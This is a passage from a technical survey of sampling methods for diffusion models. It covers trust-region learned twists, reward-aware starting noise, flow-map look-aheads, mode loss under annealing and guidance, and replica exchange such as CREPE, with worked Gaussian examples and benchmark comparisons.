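A neural network can represent many more drifts than three fixed fields can, but it is harder to fit. Ren and colleagues trained one to minimise the same variance on a Gaussian mixture. Its discrepancy fell to 0.091 after nine rounds and then rose, ending at 0.199 after twenty. The linear fit reached 0.017 in 8 seconds, while the nine rounds took 544 seconds. They built the network only as a prototype for comparison, so a better-tuned one might do well.

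Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a twist and try to prevent this kind of instability. Their sampler multiplies the model's probability for each possible next state by the twist at that state. The incremental weight is then the average twist over the model's next step, divided by the twist at the current state. The exact Doob h-function equals its average over the next step, so if it is used as the twist, every incremental weight is 1 and the weights have no variance.

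The difficulty is learning this function from a handful of paths. When the current sampler is far from the target, one path has nearly all the weight and the network learns to imitate that path. The trust-region method limits each update:

1. Run SMC with the current twist and record each particle's path and path weight w.
2. Replace each weight by w^τ, with τ between 0 and 1, and normalise.
3. Train the network to make the heavily weighted paths more likely.
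4. Repeat with the new twist.

The exponent τ comes from an optimisation problem. Among all path distributions within a KL divergence ε of the current sampler, the one closest to the target has weights of the form w^τ. If the log weights are Gaussian with variance ω, the divergence is τ²ω/2 and the tempered weights have an ESS fraction of exp(−2ε). At ε = 0.2, the value used for text, this fraction is 67%, however far away the target is. However, the constraint slows progress towards the target. In the shifted Gaussian example, an exact update with ε = 0.2 moves the mean by √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so reaching λ = 3 takes five updates.

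For images, the network outputs a shift to the random noise in each step. Step 3 then amounts to a regression that trains the network to predict the noise drawn along the highly rewarded paths. For text, the network adds a number to the log probability of each candidate token. The method uses only reward values, so the reward can be a black box. The networks are small, with 64 hidden channels for images, and each update takes 120 gradient steps for text or 200 for images.

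Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates steadily reduce the variance of the weights, but a network that fits an update badly can lose this improvement. Their experiments measure rewards and diversity, not ESS. In the main text experiment, they steered the text diffusion model MDLM towards low perplexity, meaning text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. All the methods below sampled 48 paths.

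| Method | Perplexity | Grammar score | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 48 | 44.1 | 0.371 | 0.904 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, perplexity reward | 36.7 | 0.393 | 0.888 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, perplexity and grammar reward | 31.1 | 0.710 | 0.876 |
| Learned twist, perplexity and grammar reward | 29.8 | 0.727 | 0.833 |

The headline comparison, between the second and last rows, changes both the reward and the method. Giving Feynman–Kac steering a mixed reward closes about 80% of the perplexity gap and nearly all of the grammar gap. Beyond that, the twist slightly improves perplexity but reduces diversity.

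On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with eight sampled paths per prompt, the learned twist reached an ImageReward of 0.979, compared with 0.930 for Feynman–Kac steering and 0.945 for best-of-8. On GenEval, which the methods did not optimise, the learned twist scored 0.601, compared with 0.630 for Feynman–Kac steering and 0.670 for best-of-8. The results on Stable Diffusion XL were similar. The comparison gives each method the same number of sampled paths but does not count the learned twist's 200 training steps, so best-of-8 looks like the better choice here.

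### Starting from better noise

In the exact theory, the starting noise remains Gaussian, provided that the sampler adds enough noise along the way to make the result independent of the starting noise. Recent image generators such as FLUX.1-schnell instead produce a picture in a few nearly straight steps, so the starting noise strongly influences the result, and a one-step prediction from pure noise already resembles a picture.

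Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, therefore spend part of the computation on choosing the starting particles. They argue that later correction is difficult because the guidance term is proportional to g_t², which vanishes towards t = 0, and because the modes grow apart as the noise falls. Their starting distribution is

π_1(x) ∝ N(x; 0, I) exp(λ r(D_1(x))),

where D_1(x) is the one-step prediction. A crude way to approximate it is to draw many noises and keep those with the highest predicted reward. The Ψ-Sampler runs a Markov chain instead.

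An ordinary Langevin chain with an accept-or-reject test fails because FLUX noise has 65,536 coordinates. Each Langevin step slightly distorts the Gaussian in every coordinate, the errors add up, and the test rejects nearly every move. The Ψ-Sampler uses a preconditioned Crank–Nicolson Langevin step:

x′ = ρx + √(1−ρ²) [ξ + (√h/2) λ∇r(D_1(x))], with ρ = (1−h/4)/(1+h/4).

Without the reward gradient, x′ is exactly Gaussian whenever x is, because ρ² and 1−ρ² sum to 1. The test then depends only on the change in reward, so large moves remain possible in high dimensions. States taken at regular intervals along the chain become the starting particles for SMC. In tests on object layout, object counts and aesthetic quality, Yoon and colleagues found that these particles led to higher target rewards than those from Gaussian noise, the keep-the-best approach or standard Langevin chains.

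The method replaces one source of error with another. The SMC weights correct the moves after the start, but this correction is valid only if the starting particles follow π_1. If the chain that generates those particles has not converged, the later weights do not remove the resulting error.

Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, agree that Gaussian starts are inadequate. If only a fraction ε of starting noises lead to high reward and the gap in reward is large enough, the KL divergence of π_1 from the Gaussian is at least of order log(1/ε). By the result of Chatterjee and Diaconis, SMC then needs a number of particles that grows as a power of 1/ε. But they argue that a reward-aware chain can get stuck when the reward is difficult. If the prompt specifies four objects in four boxes, for example, a chain may find noise that places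 two of them correctly. Small changes to the noise do not help, and the acceptance test rejects changes large enough to rearrange the picture.

PATHS runs four chains whose rewards are divided by increasing temperatures, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. The hotter chains explore more freely, and occasional replica-exchange swaps pass their high-reward samples to the coldest chain, which supplies the starting particles. Like the Ψ-Sampler, it needs reward gradients but no training.

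Oh and colleagues compared the methods on FLUX.1-schnell, giving each method 1,000 reward evaluations. The methods with reward-aware starts used half of these for the start. "Best of 4" runs four independent chains at temperature 1 and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Measure | Twisted Diffusion Sampler, Gaussian start | Ψ-Sampler | Best of 4 | PATHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout score, 30 simple prompts | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.450 |
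| Layout score, 20 complex prompts | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.265 | 0.266 |
| ImageReward, the same complex prompts | 1.034 | 0.625 | 0.781 | 1.411 |
| Counting error, 30 simple prompts | 1.305 | 0.644 | 0.763 | 0.963 |
| Counting error, 30 complex prompts | 3.250 | 4.181 | 2.463 | 1.725 |

The Ψ-Sampler beats the Gaussian start on simple prompts and loses to it on complex ones, which fits the account of trapped chains. PATHS clearly helps with complex counting, but it is worse than independent chains on simple counting. On complex layouts, it barely changes the layout score it was optimising but scores higher on ImageReward, which was not used in the sampling. Each row covers only 20 or 30 prompts and has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. The scores also measure how well each method finds high rewards, so they do not show whether the starting particles follow π_1.

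### Looking ahead with a flow map

Most of the samplers so far judge a noisy state by the reward of its denoised estimate. At high noise, this estimate is an average over many possible pictures and looks like a blur, so a reward model trained on sharp pictures gives little useful information about it. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, replace it with a flow map, a network that jumps from a noisy state directly to the end of its noise-free path. Write F_t(x) for that endpoint. Their method, Flow Map Trajectory Tilting, uses the log twist

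u_t(x) = (1−t) λ r(F_t(x)).

This choice simplifies the weights. The sampler combines the model's noise-free velocity with a Langevin step towards the current target p_t exp(u_t). The Langevin step leaves the target invariant, so the weights depend only on the change in u_t along the velocity. The endpoint F_t(x) stays the same along the noise-free path, so u_t changes only through the factor 1−t. A particle therefore gains log weight at the rate λ r(F_t(x)), and its total log weight is λ times the look-ahead reward averaged over the generation time.

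The weights contain no derivatives, but the Langevin step needs the reward gradient through the flow map. This guidance is half as strong as the usual term g_t² ∇u_t. Sabour and colleagues also give a version with stronger guidance, but its weights include the Laplacian of u_t.

One two-dimensional test tilted a ring-shaped distribution into a zigzag, using 10,000 particles and 500 steps. When the sampler used the flow map to evaluate the reward, it resampled only 6 times and recovered the zigzag. When it used the denoised estimate or the noisy state itself, it resampled more than 150 times and the particles collapsed into blobs.

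They also prove that, for Gaussian data, a linear reward and the half-strength push, the flow map minimises the variance of the log-weight increments among all linear look-aheads. With the full push, the denoised estimate already keeps all weights equal in the shifted Gaussian example, so the theorem does not show that flow maps are better in general.

Weight variances are difficult to compare directly for images, because the variance of the estimated normalising constant can be exponentially large and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. As a proxy, Sabour and colleagues use thermodynamic length, a quantity from physics that adds up the standard deviation of the log-weight increments along the path. In the shifted Gaussian example, raising the tilt from 0 to λ covers a length of λ. If that length is divided into K equal stages, the log weights in each stage have variance λ²/K², so a shorter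 path needs fewer stages for the same ESS. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the flow map gave the shortest length of the look-aheads they compared.

Training the flow map, starting from the image generator FLUX.1 [dev], took about four hours on eight A100 processors, and the same map works for any differentiable reward. The large image tests used a search version of the method, which keeps the highest-scoring particles instead of resampling in proportion to the weights, so they provide little evidence about sampling from the tilt. On UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts, this version satisfied 74.9% of the criteria with 3,840 network evaluations per image. With the denoised estimate, it satisfied 72.9% with 11,520 evaluations, while best-of-N satisfied 73.8% with the same number.

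A more direct test of the look-ahead within SMC used DAS, an existing sampler that gradually raises the tilting strength. With 64 particles, replacing DAS's denoised estimate with a one-step flow map raised the score from 66.4% to 68.1% and used a third fewer network evaluations.

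## Lost modes and energy barriers under strong tilting

Making the weights more even helps only if every mode that matters contains at least one particle. This becomes less likely as λ or β grows, for two reasons. The energy barriers between modes rise, so particles stop crossing them. Each mode's probability also changes, sometimes so late in generation that particles can no longer move to the mode that gains probability.

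### How barriers grow

The energy of a state x is −log p(x), and the barrier between two modes is the rise in energy along the easiest route from one to the other. Raising p to the power β multiplies every energy, and therefore every barrier, by β. A sampler that makes local moves, such as Langevin steps, crosses a barrier only when its random noise carries it over the top. The average wait grows roughly as exp(β × barrier). For a barrier of 5, this factor is about 150 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 2 and 3.3 million at β = 3.

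A reward tilt changes barriers less predictably. The tilted energy is −log p(x) − λ r(x), so the barrier grows by λ times the drop in reward from the mode to the top of the barrier. With λ = 10, a drop of one unit adds 10 to the barrier, but if the reward is higher at the top than at the mode, the tilt lowers the barrier. Tilting probably raises barriers more often than it lowers them, because a picture halfway between two good pictures is rarely good itself.

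Diffusion models can reach many modes because noise lowers the barriers between them. Take two equal Gaussian modes of unit width whose centres are 30 apart, and add noise of width s. The barrier between them is about 112 without noise, 11 at s = 3, and below 1 at s = 10. A particle therefore settles into a mode while the noise is strong and stays there afterwards. With β = 2, the barrier at s = 3 is about 21, which makes the waiting time more than a billion times longer than it would be with no barrier.

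### When a different mode takes over

Particles settle into modes early in sampling, so they end up in the right proportions only if the early intermediate targets already give each mode roughly its final share. The targets on the annealing path q_t ∝ p_t^β often don't. Suppose p has two distant Gaussian modes in ten dimensions, a broad one with weight 0.9 and standard deviation 1 in every direction, and a narrow one with weight 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5. Adding noise with standard deviation s increases their variances to 1 + s² and 0.25 + s².

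Squaring a d-dimensional Gaussian with weight w and variance v gives another Gaussian, with a total mass proportional to w² v^{−d/2}. With β = 2 and d = 10, the mass of the broad mode divided by that of the narrow one is therefore

81 ((0.25 + s²)/(1 + s²))⁵.

| Noise width s | Broad mode : narrow mode |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55 : 1 |
| 1 | 7.7 : 1 |
| 0.53 | 1 : 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 : 5.6 |
| 0 | 1 : 12.6 |

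Squaring a density shifts probability toward high peaks. Without noise, the narrow mode holds a tenth of the probability under p, but its peak is 114 times as high as the broad mode's. At s = 3, the noise has blurred both modes to nearly the same width, so the difference in their heights mostly reflects their weights.

With 64 independent particles at s = 3, the chance that none is in the narrow mode is (55/56)⁶⁴, or about 31%. Reweighting cannot restore an empty mode, because it only shifts weight among existing particles. Local moves cannot refill it either, because the barrier is already too high. The ESS can stay high despite the missing mode, since particles that are all in the broad mode can have very similar weights.

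A single particle in the narrow mode is enough to get the proportions nearly right. Between s = 3 and s = 0, its weight grows by a factor of 693 relative to that of a particle in the broad mode, so one particle out of 64 ends up with about 92% of the total weight, close to the correct share of 93%. But after resampling, nearly the whole batch descends from that one particle.

Averaging many such batches still gives the narrow mode too low a share, about 64% if the weights are even within each mode, because the batches that missed it count as much as the others. Weighting each batch by its estimated normalising constant corrects this, as it does for reward tilts, because the estimate from a batch with one particle in the narrow mode is about twelve times as large as the estimate from a batch with none.

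Stronger annealing makes the problem worse. At β = 3, the broad mode leads by 334 to 1 at s = 3, but the narrow mode leads by about 1,440 to 1 at the end. A batch of 64 particles then misses the narrow mode 83% of the time. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 255 particles at β = 2 and 1,540 at β = 3.

Grenioux and Noble (2026) call such shifts mode switching, or mass teleportation, in *Diffusion-based Annealed Boltzmann Generators*. They describe it as a fault of tempering paths, which raise the exponent gradually, whereas a plain diffusion path keeps each mode's share constant. In the example, the broad mode holds 90% of p_t at every noise level where the modes are separate. The shares change along the annealing path because it applies the power after the noise.

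Adding noise to the annealed target itself would keep 93% of the probability in the narrow mode at every noise level. A batch of 64 particles would then practically never miss the narrow mode, and would miss the broad one less than 1% of the time. But the score of that path is intractable. Extra noise levels make each shift in the weights smaller, but they do not put particles into an empty mode. The global barrier, which measures the total difficulty of a path, helps to space these levels.

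Reward tilts have the same problem when the twist is inaccurate. With the exact Doob h-function, every intermediate target is a noised version of the tilt, so the modes' shares stay constant. But if two modes differ in reward by R and the look-ahead at high noise does not reflect the difference, the better mode's share relative to the other must grow by a factor of e^{λR} after the particles have separated into modes. At λR = 5, this factor is 148. Guidance alone cannot correct this, since plug-in guidance often fails to select between modes, as Dandapanthula and Boffi showed.

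### A mode too rare for any batch

*METALICA* (Omidi, Gsponer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for proteins. Researchers often tilt a model towards a rare molecular shape and use SMC to sample the tilted target. The rarer the shape, the stronger the tilt has to be, and the fewer particles start near it. The batch must be large enough to include particles in the rare region before the tilt can act on them, so memory is usually the limit.

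Omidi and colleagues ran their test on BioEmu, a diffusion model that generates protein structures, with a very stable protein, 1BTA. One of 20,000 ordinary samples was unfolded. They replaced the batch with a long Markov chain and tracked the fraction of the folded protein's contacts that remained. They also added a penalty that grew at each value of this fraction the chain visited. This procedure, called metadynamics, gradually pushes the chain out of the folded state. It produced about 680 unfolded structures in 6,000 samples, while SMC produced none on the same budget.

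The estimated frequency of the unfolded state remains uncertain. The free energy difference was estimated at 13.3, which implies about one unfolded sample in 600,000. At that rate, a set of 20,000 ordinary samples would include an unfolded structure only about 3% of the time, yet the set drawn did include one. The method also needs a coordinate that separates the states of interest, which a user may not know in advance.

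### A good energy histogram after collapse

A sampler can lose most of its modes and still score well on a standard test. He et al. showed this by varying c_a and c_b, the fractions of the annealed score term in their sampling and noising steps, including pairs whose sum is far from 1, which make the weights uneven.

They annealed a 10-dimensional Gaussian mixture from temperature 1 to 1/3 (β = 3), using the exact score and 100 batches of 500 particles. With c_a = 1.0 and c_b = −0.6, the ESS was low and the samples collapsed onto some of the modes, close to their centres, but the energy histogram matched the reference well. With c_a = 0.8 and c_b = 0.2, the ESS was higher and the samples covered almost all the modes, but a few particles strayed from the modes and the energy histogram fitted less well. Comparing the settings by energy alone would therefore favour the first, despite its poorer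 mode coverage.

A histogram of sample energies can fail to reveal a lost mode, because a sample's energy doesn't identify which mode it came from. Two Gaussian modes with the same width and peak height produce the same distribution of energies, so a sampler that visits only one produces the same histogram as a sampler that visits both. Measuring the share of samples in each mode, as Grenioux and Noble do in their benchmarks, would reveal the loss. That requires knowing where the modes are, which is easy for an artificial mixture but usually impossible for images.

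He et al. found a similar pattern with 13 Lennard-Jones particles, annealed from temperature 2 to 1 in 50 batches of 500. The energy histogram was more accurate in the settings where the weights varied most. This distribution has one sharply peaked mode, so it can be represented by samples with little variety. Even if all 500 draws in a batch become copies of one configuration, that configuration tends to fit the mode well because its weight was high. With more even weights, the sampler occasionally keeps a worse one. But if every batch collapsed this way, the 25,000 samples would contain only 50 distinct configurations.

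He et al. conclude that users who need the whole distribution should aim for the highest possible ESS, while users who want one good sample may do better with a slightly lower one. This is sensible advice for choosing between settings of the same sampler.

### Mode collapse under classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance reduces diversity even without weights or resampling. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, a November 2026 study by Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, derives a formula for which samples the noise-free sampler favours. In their model, the unprompted distribution is a single Gaussian with covariance Σ. The prompted distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with the same covariance, whose centres μ_k are equally far from the unprompted mean. They chose this model because real image generators produce much cruder pictures without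 a prompt.

Let the unprompted mean be zero. The unprompted velocity is then zero too, so guidance simply multiplies the prompted velocity by β. That velocity is a weighted average of the centres μ_k times the rate at which a_t changes. The weights are proportional to

π_k exp(a_t xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k),

where π_k is the share of component k. If we multiply every centre and the covariance by β, the two factors cancel in the exponent and the weights stay the same. The guided velocity is therefore the ordinary velocity of an enlarged mixture, with centres βμ_k and covariance βΣ.

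To produce this enlarged mixture, the sampler would have to start from noise with covariance βΣ. It actually starts from noise with covariance Σ, so starting points near zero are too common. In n dimensions, the output density is the enlarged mixture multiplied by

β^{n/2} exp(−((β−1)/(2β)) ‖z(x)‖²),

where z(x) is the starting noise that leads to x, with its length measured relative to Σ. Guidance has two effects in this model. It exaggerates the features that distinguish each component, and it pulls samples towards the one image that grows from zero noise.

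Pfrommer and colleagues also bound the collapse by proving that, however large β becomes, the extra factor around the zero-noise image never falls off faster than a Gaussian with covariance Σ. But a small mode can still lose its share, because guidance also moves the modes farther apart. In one dimension, the paths of the noise-free sampler never cross, so we can calculate each mode's share from its range of starting points. If the smaller of two well-separated modes has a share π without guidance, its guided share is Φ(√β Φ⁻¹(π)), where Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Because π is below one half, this share tends to zero as β grows.

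The geometric average that guidance is meant to sample loses the smaller mode even faster, since it raises the ratio of the two shares to the power β. For an initial share of 40%, the results are:

| β | Smaller mode under guidance | Smaller mode under the geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 31% | 16% |
| 12 | 19% | 0.8% |

In this example, guidance keeps too much of the smaller mode. An exact sampler would produce even less variety at β = 12, so sampler error does not explain the loss of variety in the pictures.

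Pfrommer and colleagues tested the predicted direction of collapse on FLUX-Klein, a 9-billion-parameter image generator. They wrote prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They kept the 29 of 54 candidate prompts that produced both outcomes often enough without extra guidance. They generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at five guidance strengths from 1 to 12, and a vision-language model labelled the outcomes.

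Starting FLUX-Klein from exactly zero noise gives pictures with heavy artefacts, so only the coarse patterns, which determine the layout, were removed from the noise. The outcome of these runs was the prediction. For prompts that initially split almost evenly between two outcomes, the share of pictures with the predicted outcome grew with the guidance strength, but both outcomes still occurred at β = 12.

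This supports the theory, with some reservations. The main results show the five prompts with the largest increases, so we cannot infer the size of a typical effect from them. The prediction also uses pictures generated at β = 12, which makes it an easier test than predicting from the unguided model. The theory assumes that the prompted and unprompted distributions have equal covariances, which Pfrommer and colleagues consider unrealistic.

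Guided samples are independent, so a user who generates enough pictures will still find the smaller mode, though at a reduced rate. In a particle batch, a mode that loses all its particles stays empty for the rest of the run.

### Suppressed by the target or lost by the sampler

Fewer modes are often the correct result. In the ten-dimensional example, the broad mode's share should fall from 90% to 7% because the target is the annealed distribution. Losing the narrow mode would still be an error.

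Under a reward tilt, the relative probability of two samples x and y is

(p(x)/p(y)) exp(λ(r(x) − r(y))).

At λ = 100, a difference of 0.1 in reward changes this ratio by a factor of 22,000. If two samples have equal rewards, their ratio stays the same at every λ, so a correct solution that is a thousand times rarer under p than another correct solution stays a thousand times rarer however strongly we reward correctness.

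The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the same reward-tilted distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) shows that this optimum tends to concentrate its probability when the penalty is weak or when all correct answers earn the same reward. The loss of diversity then follows from the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. The paper's remedy is to rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region, which improved both diversity and performance for language models and for models that generate molecules. At inference time, too, a better sampler cannot add variety that the target lacks, so a user who wants more has to change the reward, λ or β.

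Comparing two samplers on the same target can show when the sampler is responsible for low diversity. *ENCORE* (2026) applied an ImageReward tilt to the fast image generator DMD2, with 32 prompts and 32 pictures per prompt. Feynman–Kac steering and a replica-exchange sampler achieved comparable rewards. The mean diversity score, which roughly counts the distinct pictures in a set, was 1.47 for Feynman–Kac steering and 3.28 for replica exchange. The reward tilt alone cannot explain this gap, because both samplers had the same target. No exact samples from the tilted distribution are available, so we cannot tell from this comparison how diverse the pictures should be.

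Repeated runs provide another check. If independent runs end in different modes, the sampler is losing some of them. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that no mode has been lost, because runs can all miss the same one. In the two-mode example at β = 3, 83% of batches would have no samples in the narrow mode, although it should hold more than 99.9% of the probability.

### Heating the target during training

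If the energy function is known, a sampler can learn about distant modes during training, when the barriers can be lowered temporarily. Raising the target density to an exponent below 1 heats the target and lowers its barriers. At an exponent of 0.2, a barrier of 5 becomes 1, and the waiting factor falls from about 150 to 3.

Heating helps only if the cooling is slow enough. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to a target, when the target is a mixture of two Gaussians. Starting at a high temperature robustly reduces the risk that the fit covers only one mode, but a higher starting temperature requires a longer cooling time.

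*Continuously Tempered Diffusion Samplers* (Erives, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses higher temperatures to help train a sampler from an energy function, without any data. A neural network learns a velocity field that carries samples from a simple starting distribution to the target along a path of intermediate densities. The velocity must satisfy the continuity equation, which means that probability at a point changes only by flowing in or out. Training penalises violations of this equation at a set of points. If none of those points lie in a particular mode, training does not push the network to send samples there.

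Earlier methods find training points by running Langevin dynamics along the path with the help of the partly trained velocity. This often leaves the points stuck behind barriers. Erives and colleagues make the temperature a variable that moves together with each point:

1. Each point has an extra coordinate ξ, which determines the exponent β(ξ) on the density. The exponent is exactly 1 when ξ is near zero and falls smoothly to a minimum value as ξ moves away.
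2. Langevin dynamics moves the point and ξ together. When ξ drifts outwards, the target heats up and the point can cross barriers. When ξ returns, the point cools down, possibly in a different mode.
3. The network trains on points at all temperatures, with the temperature as an input. It also learns the free energy at each temperature, which keeps the points from gathering at only the hottest or coldest levels.
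4. To generate samples after training, the user sets the exponent to 1 and follows the learned velocity.

The flat regions of β(ξ) ensure that points spend time at exactly the target temperature and at the highest temperature. Without them, the exponent would vary over a continuous range, and a point would almost never be at exactly either temperature.

One test of continuous tempering used a two-dimensional mixture of 40 narrow Gaussians. The starting distribution was compact so that it would not already cover the distant modes. The Wasserstein distance to the target was 23.90 when the training points followed only the learned velocity and 20.11 for the best earlier method with Langevin dynamics. Continuous tempering reduced it to 12.87, or to 14.70 with importance weights during training.

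The ranking changes under a second measure, which grows when a sampler gives too little probability to parts of the target. Its value was 19.77 for the best earlier method, 19.91 for tempering without weights and 15.35 for tempering with weights. Unweighted tempering therefore moved the samples closer to the target overall without clearly improving coverage of missed regions. Erives and colleagues suspect that poor early estimates of the free energy bias the weighted version towards high temperatures, which may explain its larger Wasserstein distance. They leave higher-dimensional targets to future work. The method requires training a new sampler, so it cannot recover lost modes when the user has only a pretrained image generator.

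## Replica exchange along the noise levels

Replica exchange can refill an empty mode without retraining the model. An SMC batch passes from noise to data only once, so if a mode has lost all its particles by the time the barriers between modes are high, it stays empty. Replica exchange keeps one sample at every noise level, and new samples keep moving from noise to data for as long as the run lasts.

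### Classical replica exchange

Physicists and statisticians developed the method, also known as parallel tempering, for targets whose density they could compute up to a constant. Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering*, analyse its standard form. Take a path of distributions π_0, …, π_M, where π_0 is the target and π_M is easy to sample. The sampler holds one sample x_m for each distribution and alternates two steps:

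1. Move every sample with a Markov chain step that leaves its own distribution invariant, and replace x_M with a fresh draw from π_M.
2. Propose to exchange neighbours x_{m−1} and x_m, and accept with probability

min{1, π_{m−1}(x_m) π_m(x_{m−1}) / [π_{m−1}(x_{m−1}) π_m(x_m)]}.

The unknown constants cancel. With this rule, the long-run distribution of x_m is π_m at every level, so after a burn-in period successive values of x_0 are samples from the target. Samples cross between modes at the levels where the barriers are low, and the swaps carry them to the target.

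A sample can take part in only one swap at a time, so the sampler handles the even-numbered pairs in one iteration and the odd-numbered pairs in another. Strictly alternating between the two sets works much better than choosing one at random. If the sampler accepted every swap, a sample would move from one end of the noise levels to the other in about M iterations with alternation, but would follow a random walk with random choices and take on the order of M² iterations.

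### Swapping without densities

The classical rule compares two densities at the same point, but a diffusion model provides neither density. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (Zhang, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) builds on an idea from physics in which each sample moves along a short path towards its neighbour's level before a swap. Its targets still have known densities. *CREPE* (He, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) adapts these path swaps to pretrained diffusion models by replacing the unknown density ratio with a ratio of transition probabilities.

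Let y be the sample at noise level t−h and x the sample at the noisier level t. One swap in CREPE has four steps:

1. Add noise to y until it reaches level t, and call the result x*.
2. Denoise x until it reaches level t−h, with guidance if available, and call the result y*.
3. Compute two SMC weights: w(x→y*) for the denoising move just made, and w(x*→y) for the move that would undo the noising.
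4. Replace x by x* and y by y* with probability α = min{1, w(x→y*) / w(x*→y)}. Otherwise keep x and y.

The weight is the one that SMC uses for annealing and reward tilts. If A and B are the sampler's denoising and noising steps, and K⁻ and K⁺ are the model's own,

w(x→y) = [K⁻(y | x) / K⁺(x | y)]^β · exp(u_{t−h}(y) − u_t(x)) · B(x | y) / A(y | x).

When the move takes several small steps, the transition ratios multiply along the path. Omidi and colleagues derive α by regrouping the factors of the ordinary Metropolis–Hastings acceptance ratio for the pair, so SMC and replica exchange need the same quantities.

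In the shifted Gaussian example, with p = N(0,1), r(x) = x and λ = 3, two levels with signal coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 have intermediate targets N(1.8, 1) and N(2.4, 1). Suppose the noisier level holds x = 2.0, the cleaner one holds y = 2.5, and there is no guidance. Noising and denoising both multiply the sample by 0.75 and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.66. Suppose noising y gives x* = 1.8 and denoising x gives y* = 2.1. The log weight of the denoising move from x to y* is 3 × (0.8 × 2.1 − 0.6 × 2.0) = 1.44, and that of the move from x* to y is 3 × (0.8 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 1.8) = 2.76. The sampler accepts the swap with probability exp(1.44 − 2.76), or 27%. With exact guidance, all the weights would be equal and the sampler would accept every swap. Good guidance therefore helps replica exchange for the same reason it helps SMC, which is that it makes the weights more equal.

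CREPE alternates between even and odd pairs and redraws the noisiest sample from a Gaussian at every iteration. A Langevin step at each level is optional because the noising and denoising moves already add randomness. Acceptance rates between nearly clean levels are often low in high dimensions, so the sampler can stop swapping at a small positive t and finish each sample with ordinary guided denoising.

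### How swaps correct the share of each mode

In the ten-dimensional example from the previous section, with β = 2, the narrow mode holds one in 56 samples at noise width 3 but about 93% of the probability under the target. We consider a single swap between the noisy level and the target, and assume that fresh samples keep arriving at the noisy level in the right proportions and that the weights are even within each mode.

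The narrow mode's weight grows by a factor of 693 relative to the broad mode's. At the clean level, a narrow-mode sample therefore always replaces a broad-mode sample, while a broad-mode sample replaces a narrow-mode one with probability 1/693. On average, the clean level takes 56 attempts to receive its first narrow-mode sample and then stays in the narrow mode for about 706. The ratio of these times, 12.6, is the correct ratio of the two modes' shares. Replica exchange doesn't need a large batch, but the run must last many thousands of attempts before the shares average out.

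### The trade with sequential Monte Carlo

Suppose SMC resamples M times, with K denoising steps between resamplings, and CREPE uses M noise levels separated by K steps. Each CREPE iteration swaps only half of the pairs of neighboring levels but simulates both directions for each pair, so it takes about MK network evaluations, the same as one SMC particle.

| | SMC, N particles | Replica exchange, N iterations |
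|---|---|---|
| Network evaluations | MKN | MKN |
| Samples held in memory | N | One per level |
| Running time on parallel hardware | One pass from noise to data | Grows with N |
| Dependence between samples | Shared ancestors within a batch, none between batches | Neighbouring iterations correlated |
| Burn-in | None | Required |
| Effect of changing the target | Restart from noise | Continue from the current samples |

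Omidi and colleagues conclude that SMC suits users with plenty of memory and little time, while replica exchange suits the opposite case. But how much memory replica exchange saves depends on the number of noise levels. Experiments by He and colleagues used between 32 and 601 levels, so CREPE would save little memory compared with an SMC batch of a few hundred particles.

They also compared SMC and CREPE on a one-dimensional mixture, drawing 150,000 samples with each. SMC in batches of 4, 10 or 100 found every mode but gave them visibly wrong proportions of samples, while one long CREPE run came much closer to the correct proportions. The SMC batches were weighted equally instead of by their normalising constants, which would have corrected this bias, so the test is stronger evidence against the usual way of pooling small batches than against SMC itself.

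CREPE's acceptance rule assumes a perfect model and no discretization error. When these assumptions fail, He et al. warn that the resulting errors can accumulate over the iterations, whereas separate SMC batches don't carry errors from one batch to the next because each starts afresh.

### Changing the target during a run

He et al. tested a change of target on a large two-dimensional maze. They trained a diffusion model on short paths of 64 points through the maze, then sampled several paths jointly, with a reward for joining them into one long route. The reward penalised the distance from the first point to the start, from the last point to the goal, and from the end of each short path to the beginning of the next. A route counted as a success if all these gaps were small and no point touched a wall.

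The success rate, averaged over five pairs of start and goal, was 8.5% in the first 50,000 iterations, 59.7% in the next 50,000 and 84.6% in the 50,000 after that. CompDiffuser, an earlier method that trains a model to connect given endpoints, reached 68% under a slightly looser definition of success. Burn-in was long, and with 601 noise levels, 100,000 iterations take about 60 million network evaluations for each short path. This was feasible because the network had only five layers.

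At iteration 100,000, a reward was added for passing through a new intermediate point. The routes passed through it after about 1,000 more iterations, and the success rate for reaching the goal dropped slightly but stayed high. SMC would have to restart from noise. The speed of adaptation presumably depends on how far the new target is from the old one, since here most of each route could stay the same.

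The reward strength needed tuning. If it was too low, the short paths did not join up, and if it was too high, the sampler rejected every swap at some noise levels.

### The global barrier

A single level with no accepted swaps cuts the target off from the noise. Syed and colleagues measure the flow along the whole path by counting round trips, in which a sample starts at the noisy end, reaches the target and returns. Let r_m be the average probability of rejecting a swap between levels m−1 and m. With strict alternation, the number of round trips per iteration is

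τ = 1 / (2 + 2 Σ_m r_m/(1−r_m)).

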